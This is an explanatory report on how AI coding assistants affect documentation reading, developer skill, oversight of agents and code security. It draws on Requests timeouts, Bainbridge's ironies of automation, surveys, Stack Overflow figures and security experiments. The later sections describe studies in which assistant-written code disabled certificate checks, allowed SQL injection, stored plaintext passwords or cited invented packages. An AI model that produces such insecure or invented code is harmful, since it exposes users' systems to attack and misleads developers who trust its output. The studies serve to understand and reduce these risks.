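# AI coding assistants and the decline of documentation reading: skill, verification and accountability in software engineering

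## What documentation does and what coding assistants changed

Software documentation is written material that explains how a library, an interface or a whole system should behave. It includes reference pages, tutorials and release notes, and it covers things the code does not show, such as known limits and the reasons for a design. Programmers working with an unfamiliar library used to read its documentation, or look for an answer from someone who had, and then work out the problem themselves. AI coding assistants shorten this process. They use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write or explain code, so a programmer can finish a task without opening the documentation.

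How much programmers lose by not reading documentation depends on what they would have learned from it. If documentation only explained how to get code to run, an assistant that produces running code would replace it with little loss.

### What code and tests leave out

Code fully records what a program does, and a patient reader can find most defaults in it. It is harder to tell from the code whether the developers intended a given behaviour. Tests leave a different gap, because developers write them for the situations they think of. A limit they have never heard of tends to go untested, even when all the tests pass.

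Requests, for example, is a library that Python programmers use to fetch data from web servers. By default it checks a server's certificate, the digital proof of a site's identity, and stops with an error if the check fails. A developer can turn the check off by adding `verify=False`, and the program still runs and passes its tests. But the maintainers warn on the *Advanced Usage* page of the official documentation that this setting exposes the program to man-in-the-middle attacks, where an intruder between two machines poses as the server.

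Other warnings on that page concern limits that few people would guess. One function for reading a response line by line loses data if a program calls it more than once. Proxy settings in the machine's environment override those a programmer attaches to a session (a proxy is a go-between server), so the same program can behave differently on a laptop and on the company's server. In the quickstart guide to Requests, the maintainers also point out that a failed request can still return valid JSON, a common data format, because some servers use it for their error messages. A program that doesn't check the status separately would treat the error message as data.

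Documentation also records a project's history. Before version 2.16, Requests came with its own list of trusted certificate authorities, which was updated only with new releases. Anyone running an old version without a certain extra package could be relying on a badly outdated list. Documentation can also explain design choices. If a server sends text without naming its character encoding, Requests assumes ISO-8859-1, an old Western European standard. The maintainers chose this default because the web's formal specification, RFC 2616, required it. A developer who knows that will see why Polish names come out garbled, and will set the encoding by hand instead of hunting for a bug elsewhere.

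Sometimes there is a reason for a default that hardly anyone would choose today. In 2010 a user complained on the Python bug tracker that Python's built-in web modules wait "a surprisingly long time" for a server that has stopped responding. The user conceded that a better default might break existing programs, and asked for a prominent note in the documentation instead. Someone who read only the code would see the long wait but would not know about this compromise.

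### One web request, three developers

Requests has the same trap. Suppose three developers each have to write code that requests stock levels from a supplier's server every ten minutes for a shop's website. The simplest version, `requests.get(url)`, works until the server accepts a connection and then sends nothing. According to the documentation's section on *Timeouts*, Requests sets no time limit unless the programmer gives one, and code without a limit "may hang for minutes or more". The fix is to add one argument, as in `requests.get(url, timeout=10)`.

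Pylint's *missing-timeout / W3101* also supports this. It describes a warning in Pylint, a program that scans Python code for likely mistakes, and gives Requests as its example of a library whose calls can hang indefinitely. ProxiesAPI's *making python requests without timeout*, a page on a company's website, wrongly states that timeouts apply by default, so a developer could pick up the error without any AI being involved.

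The developer who reads the documentation finds the missing argument and also learns that there are two time limits. The connect timeout is how long the program waits to reach the server. The documentation recommends setting it slightly above a multiple of three seconds, the usual interval before a computer resends a lost packet. The read timeout is how long the program then waits for the server to send something. She has probably also scrolled past the warnings about certificates and proxies, and may remember one of them when it matters, though people skim and she may not. Reading took her perhaps a quarter of an hour for one line of code.

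She can also read carefully and still get it wrong, because a ten-second timeout sounds like a limit on the whole call. Requests relies on a lower-level library, urllib3, whose read timeout limits only the gap between one piece of data and the next, according to a copy of its documentation on the site of Furo, a tool for formatting such pages. If the supplier's server sends one byte every nine seconds, a ten-second limit never triggers, and a reply of 1,000 bytes takes two and a half hours. In a 2017 thread on the Python mailing list, programmers disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Jon Ribbens thought a timeout should stop an operation when the time runs out, while Chris Angelico thought it was meant to detect that something had stopped working altogether.

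A second developer asks an assistant how to make the request and what can go wrong. If the answer is correct, which is likely for such a widely used library, he learns in a minute that Requests has no default time limit and why he should set one. He may know as much about this as someone who read the page, possibly more, since he can also ask what happens when a server sends its data very slowly. But he misses anything he did not ask about and the assistant did not mention, plausibly including the proxy warning. He is also taking the explanation on trust until he opens the documentation or points his program at a server that never answers, either of which would take a few minutes.

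A third developer tells an assistant to build the feature, and we assume again that it does the job well. The code sets a timeout, checks the status, retries after a failure and comes with tests, so it may well be better than what the careful reader would have written. She knows that the stock levels arrive. If she looks through the changes, she will see `timeout=10` and can ask about it, but delegating doesn't require her to look, and suppose she doesn't. Some months later the supplier's server slows down and needs twelve seconds at busy times, and the requests begin to fail. Someone who knew about read timeouts would have a short list of likely causes, but she has only an error message. She can give that to the assistant too, and it may fix the problem by raising the limit to sixty seconds. She may not realise that the new limit also settles a business decision, which is whether the shop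 would rather show old stock figures or wait up to a minute for fresh ones.

Not every developer needs to read all the documentation. A team that runs Pylint gets a warning about every missing timeout, so nobody needs to remember the rule. However, Pylint checks only whether a timeout is set, not whether ten seconds is suitable for a particular supplier.

### Completion, chat and agents

How much of the work a developer sees depends on the kind of assistant. Line completion, which GitHub Copilot made popular from 2021, suggests the next line or lines while the developer types. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion and still decides how the program fits together. With a chat assistant, familiar since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the developer describes a problem, gets an answer containing code, and has to move that code into the project, usually with some changes. A coding agent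 reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands by itself over many steps. It can run the tests, try again if they fail, and look up documentation as it goes. The developer may see nothing until a finished set of changes is ready for review.

Most of the experiments tested older chat tools, while much current work goes through agents, which makes the research harder to apply. Measurements of how often a 2023 model wrote faulty code are now mostly of historical interest. Findings about what people learn while a tool does the work should stay relevant longer because people have not changed, although they see less of the work when an agent does it.

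The tools have changed a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. On METR's original plot, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

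The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of ten hours, for example, could really be anything from about 4 to 23. Fithian also found, on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

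At its time horizon, a model fails half the time, so someone or something has to tell the good results from the bad. For a developer who supervises an agent, that matters more than the horizon's exact value, as does the fact that the fastest gains have come where a computer can check the results. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. In the stock example, a computer can check whether the request succeeds, but how long the shop should wait is closer to judgment.

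Agents already write most of the code at the companies that build these models. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The figure comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. According to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), Claude's share of code merged into production was just over 80% in May, up from single digits in February 2025, when the company released its agent Claude Code. Code contributions and merged code may not match exactly as measures, since the prospectus does not define a contribution. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but its figures give an idea of where the work is going.

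A second figure in the same prospectus is more relevant to understanding. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. For illustration, an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, and would have to read more than nine lines a minute without a break to get through them all in an eight-hour day. Claude helps review code at Anthropic as well as write it, and it is hard to see how engineers could otherwise review this much code.

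### Supervising work one no longer does

Engineers in other industries moved from doing the work to supervising it long before programmers did. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, looked at process plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic control had left people to check that the system was working properly and take over when it was not. She argued that automation undermines a person's ability to do either.

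Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than normal. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. According to Bainbridge, this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and people who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will not understand or remember much of it. She also worried that the automated plants of her day were monitored by former manual operators who were "riding on their skills", which their successors could not be expected to have.

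Monitoring is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift.

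It is unclear how much of this applies to programming. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents, and the resemblance is clear. A senior developer who stops writing code is like the former manual operator and faces skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A junior developer who has always had an agent is like the later generation of operators and may never form the skill. But a plant can go wrong in seconds, whereas a code reviewer has time to run a test, read the documentation, or ask for an explanation of a line that looks odd. Bainbridge's paper also argues from earlier studies of operators and reports no experiment of its own, so its argument is only a hypothesis when applied to software.

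Her point about monitoring helps explain two terms common in this field. Over-trust means relying on a tool more than its reliability in the task at hand warrants. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output unchecked, is one way this happens. Leaving output unchecked is sometimes reasonable. If an agent practically never forgets a timeout, a developer can sensibly stop looking for missing ones. She over-trusts the agent if she is equally confident in its choice of ten seconds, which it had no information to support. This difference is easy to forget when a tool is good, because its mistakes are rare. If one change in a hundred has a serious fault, a reviewer will on average approve ninety-nine sound changes for each one she should reject.

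The stock example and Bainbridge's argument both suggest a sequence in which one loss leads to the next, and evidence can bear on each step. Have developers really stopped reading documentation, or do they read it in a different form? Do those who let an assistant produce the solution still learn the library? If they don't, how well do they understand the code they submit? How large does the gap grow between what a team understands and what its work requires, which some researchers call cognitive debt? Can people check code that they could not have written? When that code fails, who has to answer for it to colleagues, to a safety regulator or in court? A loss at one step need not lead to a loss at the next. A developer who has not read the documentation may still test thoroughly, and reading it does not guarantee a careful review.

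## Whether developers read less documentation

Developers who use AI report that they read less documentation when programming with it, and that they search documentation or forums far less. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 such developers to rate 26 statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Average agreement with "I search documentation or forums" fell from 4.19 without AI to 2.46 with it, the largest change for any statement. Agreement with "I read documentation to solve a problem" fell from 4.25 to 3.31.

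### Searching and reading

The statement about reading is a better guide than the one about searching, which also covers forums such as Stack Overflow. Developers can also search less without reading less. For example, a developer might ask an assistant where the Requests documentation deals with proxies and then read that section. Fewer participants reported a decline in reading than in searching. With AI, 34 of the 48 gave a lower rating for searching and only 3 a higher one. For reading, 25 gave a lower rating, 13 the same and 10 a higher one, so nearly half did not report reading less. The average rating for reading with AI stayed slightly above the midpoint of 3, so on balance the group still agreed that they read documentation.

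Mali and colleagues did not ask those ten people why. Some may open the documentation to check an assistant's output, or because they take on unfamiliar libraries they would otherwise have avoided.

These figures are less precise than their two decimal places imply. The scale measures agreement, not pages or minutes read, so a fall from 4.25 to 3.31 does not mean a fifth less reading. The respondents came from one American university's mailing list and several online communities, where people probably hold stronger opinions about AI than most programmers do. The survey did not define "with AI", so some respondents may have had line completion in mind and others an agent. The row for AI always appeared directly above the row for no AI, which encourages people to exaggerate the contrast. Many respondents also had to answer the second row from memory, and some had little experience to recall.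 Of the 14 respondents with less than five years' experience, 12 had programmed without AI for two years at most.

Mali and colleagues left another nine survey respondents out of the main results because they had never programmed with AI and could only guess. Their guesses were lower for AI on 24 of the 26 statements, and the pattern had a correlation of 0.54 with the one that real users reported. People can evidently produce a good part of this pattern from expectation alone, so the users' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it first appears, though they may still be right about their own habits.

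Developers may also remember reading more documentation before language models than they did. A rating of 4.25 describes people who read documentation routinely. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers observed developers before language models and found that they relied more on code and colleagues.

Two earlier surveys give a better idea of what the assistants replaced. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people took part in both rounds. The six tasks they asked people to rate did not include looking for information, so the evidence on this point comes from free-text answers. In the first round, one engineer said they went to ChatGPT before Stack Overflow or any search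 engine. In the second, another called AI assistants "my first source of information", and Vella and Blincoe found that people now tended to treat the habit as normal. They chose themes for their meaning rather than how often people mentioned them, so the results don't show what share of engineers work this way. One participant went back to the documentation because the assistant kept suggesting methods that no longer applied to the version in use.

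Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at one technology company in May 2025. Over 65% said they had relied on Google Search before moving to an assistant, and Stack Overflow was the next most common source. Those who felt more productive also mentioned quick access to documentation as a benefit, so some of them use the assistant to reach documentation. In both surveys, the sources people say they gave up are mostly search engines and forums. This affects documentation too, because many people used to reach it through a search engine.

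Developers who use AI assistants seem to skip some reading. The literature review *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) notes that assistants let developers start on a new framework immediately instead of working through long tutorials. But in a November 2026 study of technical debt, 6 of 20 interviewees still consulted documentation or other references before delegating unfamiliar work.

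### Questions and page views

Website figures don't depend on developers' memories. The longest record comes from Stack Overflow, but that site is a forum, so its decline is mainly evidence about whom programmers ask for help.

That decline began well before ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024) that weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or roughly 7,000 fewer each year. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they fell to 40,000, a drop about as large as that of the previous three years.

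To isolate ChatGPT's effect, the three researchers compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less opportunity or reason to switch to it. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were mathematics forums, and ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Relative to those sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 25%. The true effect was probably larger, since some people on the other sites will have switched too. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so people were taking more than trivial questions to ChatGPT.

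The decline continued after those six months. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the site's own counts, which cover only questions. Users asked 2.18 million in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022, 108,981 in 2025 and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026. They asked 1,442 in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. The site's reputation also contributed to the decline. In one sample of 968 posts by newcomers, 49% met with obstacles such as closure or silence. But newcomers had those complaints for years while the site still received more than a million questions a year, and the recent collapse is hard to explain without AI.

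People can stop asking questions on Stack Overflow and still read its some 36 million existing answers. In *Insights into Stack Overflow's traffic*, Stack Overflow (2023) reported that its visits that year were about 5% below 2022. New questions fell by 41% over the whole of 2023. The company had good reason to prefer the smaller number, and the comparison is now three years old, but it shows that questions can fall much more than visits. The company published its figure because a widely shared graph seemed to show a fall of 35% or even 50%. By its account, part of that apparent fall came from a privacy-related change to a tracking cookie in May 2022, which made its analytics service record fewer visitors.

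Figures for documentation itself are scarcer. Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages, and developers who use it have many short class names to look up. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, wrote in a GitHub comment that traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023, although Tailwind was more popular than ever (quoted in Willison 2026). Developers used to visit the site to find out which class to use, but assistants now answer those questions in the editor, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*.

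If the number of Tailwind users had doubled in those three years, a 40% fall in traffic would mean 70% fewer visits per user. But Wathan didn't say how many users there were, and installations are a poor substitute. In *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, he later put installations at over 110 million a week, but many of them presumably come from automated systems that reinstall a package for every test run.

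His comment also concerned the company's finances. People discovered its paid products through the documentation, revenue had fallen by close to 80%, and the company had laid off 75% of its engineering team the day before. As the founder, he had good reason to know his traffic figures, and perhaps to blame AI. When Tailwind joined the shopping platform Shopify later in 2026 and closed its commercial products to new customers, he did not cite AI or documentation traffic as the reason.

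Some other projects cannot tell whether they lost as much traffic. In *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a thread on the forum of the web framework Django, a contributor worried about a similar fall and pointed out that the project's website has no analytics of its own.

Even a complete record of visits would show only that browsers loaded pages, not how much developers read. One developer may study a page for an hour while another copies a class name and leaves after five seconds, and each counts as one view. Quick lookups are the easiest visits to replace with an assistant and probably the least instructive, so 40% fewer visits could mean much less than 40% less learning. But the careful reader in the stock example came across the certificate warning only because she was on the page for something else. Documentation can also reach developers without their visiting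 the page, for instance when a colleague pastes it into a chat or, increasingly, when an agent collects it.

### Agents as readers

A language model's training data usually includes a popular library's documentation, but the model's knowledge goes out of date when the library changes. Many assistants can therefore also fetch the current page. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) studied how they do this by building a small documentation site and logging every request to its server. He gave nine coding agents and six chat services the same instruction to get the documentation from the site's address, and ran each tool three times in February and March 2026.

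Five of the agents made a single request. Cline made the most, four, and also looked for a machine-readable description of the programming interface. A person might have clicked through several pages, and a publisher could have followed that path.

Server logs can help to tell these readers apart, because a program that requests a web page normally identifies itself in a line of text called the User-Agent. ChatGPT and Claude's chat service sent their own names, but most coding agents sent only the name of the general-purpose software they use for downloads. Claude Code appeared as "axios", Cursor as "got", and both Cline and Junie as "curl". Many ordinary scripts use the same software, but a publisher can narrow down the possible sources by checking the other details sent with each request and the order in which requests arrive. These patterns stayed the same in all three of Borysenko's trials,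 but an update to a tool could change them.

The usual analytics services miss most of this traffic because they rely on a script that runs in the visitor's browser to report clicks and scrolling, and most of the agents download the page without running its scripts. An agent called OpenCode, however, operates a real browser and identifies itself as ordinary Chrome, so its visit could be mistaken for a person's. A publisher who sees traffic fall may have lost readers, or the same readers may now be getting the documentation through agents.

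Borysenko gave each tool the address, so his experiment shows how agents fetch a page but not how often they choose to. Gao and Chen studied that choice in 557 real coding sessions. They found that agents searched, read or wrote documentation in the project's own files 3,033 times, and did so at least once in 57% of the sessions. Only 1.3% of these occasions involved an API reference, the detailed description of an interface that most people think of as documentation. About 60% involved text written for or by agents, either instruction files (often named AGENTS.md) in which a team tells agents how to work on the project, or plans and notes that agents had written for themselves. Less common agents are overrepresented in the sample, and correcting for that lowers the 60% figure to about 55%.

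Gao and Chen's 1.3% covers only files inside the project, and the documentation of a library such as Requests is usually on the web. The figure also leaves out anything a model learned from documentation during training. An agent that writes `timeout=10` without opening a page may be drawing on that documentation or copying a habit from the code it was trained on, and the session looks the same in both cases.

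Agents' behavior after a failure is more informative. In 2,034 cases where a test, build or tool had failed, the agent turned first to documentation in 5.4%. It read code in 31% and simply tried again in 20%. This resembles older findings that human developers preferred code to documentation. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation, though their method does not capture internal reasoning, where an agent could have done so. If the developer has also left the reading to the agent, perhaps nobody checks the code against the documentation.

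In the same sessions, agents also created or edited documentation almost as often as they consulted it (1,401 times compared with 1,615). In a separate collection of 33,097 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) by agents, 41.5% changed documentation. When the code and the documentation changed at different points, the code came first in more than four cases out of five. Documentation that an agent derives from finished code may well lack the reasons for a design, unless someone supplied them.

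### Writing for machines

Publishers have begun to prepare documentation for AI tools. The best-known method is llms.txt, a text file on a website that lists the documentation pages with short descriptions and links to versions without menus or scripts. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai proposed it in September 2024, according to a personal page called *Web Standards 2026*. The interface library Mantine updates its file with every release, according to Mantine's *LLMs.txt*. Practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) recommend plain text or Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and links, and suggest replacing instructions such as "click" with commands that a program can run. Google has opened a service that lets AI tools query about 40 million documents, which it re-indexes every 24 hours, according to PPC Land.

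Maintainers of a free library are partly trying to get it chosen. In *Improving LLM discoverability by introducing llms.txt, sitemap, MD routes, content negotiation*, a contributor to the forum of the web framework Ruby on Rails cited a benchmark in which 13 models chose the Ruby language for none of 1,267 solutions. The contributor suggested adding an llms.txt file, among other changes. The file probably wouldn't help much, because a model that never considers Ruby is unlikely to visit its website.

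A company that depends on visitors for revenue has the opposite interest. The Decoder reports that Wathan turned down a volunteer's offer to add llms.txt to Tailwind's documentation, and reasons that each question an assistant answered could lose the company a customer. The same conflict could eventually affect quality, because someone has to pay for documentation of dangerous defaults, and agents depend on it as much as people do.

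It is also unclear whether the files get much use. None of the 15 tools requested the llms.txt file on Borysenko's test site, but they already had the address of the page they needed, so an index would have been little help. A fairer test would give an agent a question about a library and let it find the right page.

### Lost or rerouted

Much of the evidence for an erosion of documentation reading shows only that programmers now ask an assistant the questions they used to put to Stack Overflow or a search engine. The two earlier surveys and the fall in new questions both support this shift, which is large. It does not follow that anyone reads less documentation, since an assistant may quote the relevant passage or link to it.

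The strongest evidence of a real loss is the lower rating for reading in the survey by Mali and colleagues. They suggest two likely reasons for it. Developers can ask the AI for information they would have looked up, so they read it in the AI's answers instead. They may also have less need to know a library because the AI writes the calls to it, in which case they stop reading about it. The survey cannot show how much each reason contributes, and Tailwind's figures fit either one. Developers probably do read less documentation themselves than they used to, but the size of the fall is unknown. Older figures may understate it because agents have taken over more of the work since 2025.

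Developers can still lose something when an agent reads the documentation for them. An agent that looks up timeouts in the Requests documentation also receives the page's other warnings, and may well use them more reliably than a person who skims. This may improve the software, but the developer who delegated the job sees only `timeout=10` and not the warnings.

A direct measure would have to record what reaches the developer. Researchers could give an assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group of developers. Over several weeks of ordinary work, and with the developers' consent, they could log which pages each developer opens, how long each page stays on the screen, and what the assistant fetches and displays. This would distinguish developers who read the original page from those who read a quoted passage, read a paraphrase or see only code. Browser logs alone would miss the quoted passages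 and paraphrases, while the assistant's logs alone would miss the pages developers open themselves. Time on the screen is only a proxy for attention, so about a week later the researchers should also ask both groups about something that the documentation states and the code does not show, such as what the read timeout in Requests limits.

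## Where programmers get their answers and how secure their code is

Developers now ask an assistant instead of opening the documentation, which matters largely because the source they use can affect the code they write. Researchers have mostly tested this with security functions, such as those that encrypt data or store passwords. Mistakes in these functions are easy to miss because insecure code often runs without an error. For example, a program that calls Requests with `verify=False` prints a warning by default but still fetches the same data, so its developer can easily ignore the warning.

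### Documentation or Stack Overflow

The clearest comparison predates AI coding assistants. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, divided 54 Android developers, most of them students, into four groups. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow, a third only two books, and the fourth those books and anything on the web. Everyone had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks.

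Each task had secure and insecure solutions. In one, participants had to switch an app to an encrypted connection, but the server's certificate carried the wrong name and caused an error. They could remove the error by writing an exception for this one certificate or by making the app accept any certificate, which would let an intruder pose as the server. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure answer, and they did not mention security in the instructions.

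In a magazine article about the experiment, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) report that the Stack Overflow group solved 67% of its tasks and the documentation group 40%. But the documentation group's working solutions were far more likely to be secure.

| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
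| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |

The documentation group and the Stack Overflow group each produced 18 solutions that were working and secure. These made up 86% of the documentation group's working solutions and 51% of the Stack Overflow group's, but the difference doesn't show that people who read documentation write more secure code. The documentation group had few insecure solutions partly because it often had nothing that worked when the time ran out. A developer with a job to finish would have kept going, and might well have tried Stack Overflow next.

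Members of the free-choice group opened more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but their results looked more like the Stack Overflow group's. They spent some time reading the documentation and then, as the deadline approached, often pasted in code from Stack Overflow.

The documentation's main weakness was a lack of usable examples. Participants who had only the documentation or the books could often explain the secure approach correctly but could not turn it into code. One said, "I almost have it, but I don't know where to put the permission". On Stack Overflow, 20 of the 41 relevant discussions that participants visited contained code ready to copy, but in 10 of those all the code was insecure. Only three of the 10 explained the risk. Some participants recognised the risk themselves but still pasted the code.

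### The first assistants

An assistant can write an example for the exact problem at hand, which the Android documentation could not do, but the example may not be secure. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people given an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model, with 14 who worked without one. Most were students, and both groups could search the web.

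The people with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. 21% of them wrote secure code for encrypting text, compared with 43% of those without it. The corresponding figures were 3% and 21% for signing a message, 12% and 29% for restricting access to one folder, and 36% and 50% for adding an entry to a database. Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed.

In the database task, for example, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands where the program expects something like a name. Only one of the 14 people without the assistant did. The assistant tended to write code that put whatever was typed directly into the database command, which works for an ordinary name.

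Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that people with an assistant produced "significantly less secure code", but the statistical evidence is weaker than this implies. Their analysis of all five tasks together gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's results.

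The signing task bears more directly on documentation, because the assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant received such a solution, added a missing library after seeing an error message, wrote tests, and submitted the code when they passed. The tests could not reveal the insecurity that the documentation warned about.

On every task, the people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Trust in the assistant seems to have been part of the problem. In the folder task, people who wrote an insecure solution rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote a secure one. This doesn't establish that distrust made the code safer, since people who knew more about security may have been both more sceptical and more competent.

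Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) got a different result in a slightly later experiment with 25 people, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*. Code written with GitHub Copilot was more secure on the harder of two problems, with an average security score of 57, compared with 50 without it. Copilot had no effect on the easier problem. The researchers suggest that people struggling to get a program working stop thinking about security, while an assistant's suggestions do not get worse under pressure. By the same reasoning, a developer who cares a lot about security might do better alone.

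### Security interfaces with and without Copilot

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study of 44 professional developers hired on a freelancing platform. Each participant did one task with Copilot and another without AI, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing. Participants could use the web throughout. Unlike those in the Android experiment, they knew that the researchers would assess the code's security as well as whether it worked.

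One task used JSSE, Java's standard interface for encrypted connections. The other used Google's version of OAuth, a system that lets a user give an application access to a Gmail inbox, for example, without sharing the password. Copilot clearly helped people get their programs working. Everyone completed the JSSE task, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. In the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 people produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without. Those with Copilot took 23 minutes instead of 62.

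None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the JSSE task, 18 of the 22 people with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. Nobody made the program check that the name on the server's certificate matched the server it was contacting. In the OAuth task, everyone left out PKCE, a safeguard that ensures the application collecting an access code is the one that asked for it.

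A few mistakes were slightly rarer with Copilot. Two people without it accepted all certificates, compared with one who had it, and two people without it sent OAuth data over an unencrypted connection. These numbers are too small to show an effect, and Zare and Assal also found that Copilot generally made no difference.

The test was demanding, since a single omission made code "not fully secure". Because all participants made the same mistake, the experiment also cannot show whether Copilot makes that mistake more or less likely. The result shows that Copilot did not come close to solving the problem, but not that it has no effect on security. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may well do better.

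The participants overestimated how secure their code was. After each task they rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". They agreed about 70% of the time and disagreed in only 11 of 88 ratings. They agreed equally often whether or not they had used Copilot, whereas Perry and colleagues had found that people with an assistant were more confident.

### People rarely ask for security

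When a developer uses an assistant, any concern about security has to come from the developer's request or from the model itself. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, seven people mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, but five of them had copied a phrase from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer still accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. Copilot corrected the mistake when the participant asked it to double-check for security.

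The researchers then tested this more widely by adding a request to 38 participants' conversations with Copilot, asking it to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". In the JSSE task, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version and added the missing name check in 42% of cases. In the OAuth task, it warned about passwords and access tokens left in files but never mentioned PKCE. The extra sentence would have helped many of these developers, but those who relied on it would have had no sign that something was still missing.

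Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, saw similar behaviour with a newer tool. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most two mentioned security in their first request, although they had just discussed it (one passage of the paper says none did, and another implies two). Only two noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the generated code took a user's identity from the incoming request, so that anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any concerns remained and learned of an attack he had not considered.

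Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants lead developers to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. Their participants' accounts make this plausible, including one who admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools". But the study had no comparison group working without AI, and developers may not have thought much about security while writing code before assistants, either. In the Android experiment, participants were asked to think aloud, and in 79% of tasks they did not mention security.

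A larger experiment separates the effect of using an AI assistant from the effect of being told to store passwords securely. For *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) hired 80 freelancers in early 2024 to write the part of a website that registers users and stores their passwords. A secure program stores only a hash, a scrambled version that cannot practically be turned back into the password. It also adds a random value called a salt before scrambling, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. The researchers told one group of 20 to use AI, another to store the passwords securely, and a third to do both, and gave the fourth neither instruction.

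Of the 20 people given no instructions, 15 first stored passwords as plain text. So did 17 of the 20 told only to use AI, and three of those given only the security instruction. First versions scored an average of 1.3 out of 7 without instructions, 0.3 with the AI instruction, 4.0 with the security instruction and 3.3 with both. People who had stored passwords as plain text then got a reminder about security, and most handed in an improved version.

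In the group given both instructions, participants who used AI scored higher than those who did not. AI may have helped them, but participants were not randomly assigned to these two subgroups. Seven people ignored the instruction to use AI, and six of them also stored plain text at first. Some may have followed neither instruction, although three believed their plain-text solution was secure.

### Invented packages and outdated interfaces

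Assistants also sometimes describe things that don't exist, a mistake rarely found in documentation. A language model produces text that fits the patterns in its training data, and an invented function or package can fit them as well as a real one. One engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues said "sometimes it says garbage very confidently", complaining that an assistant had described parts of her own project that were not there.

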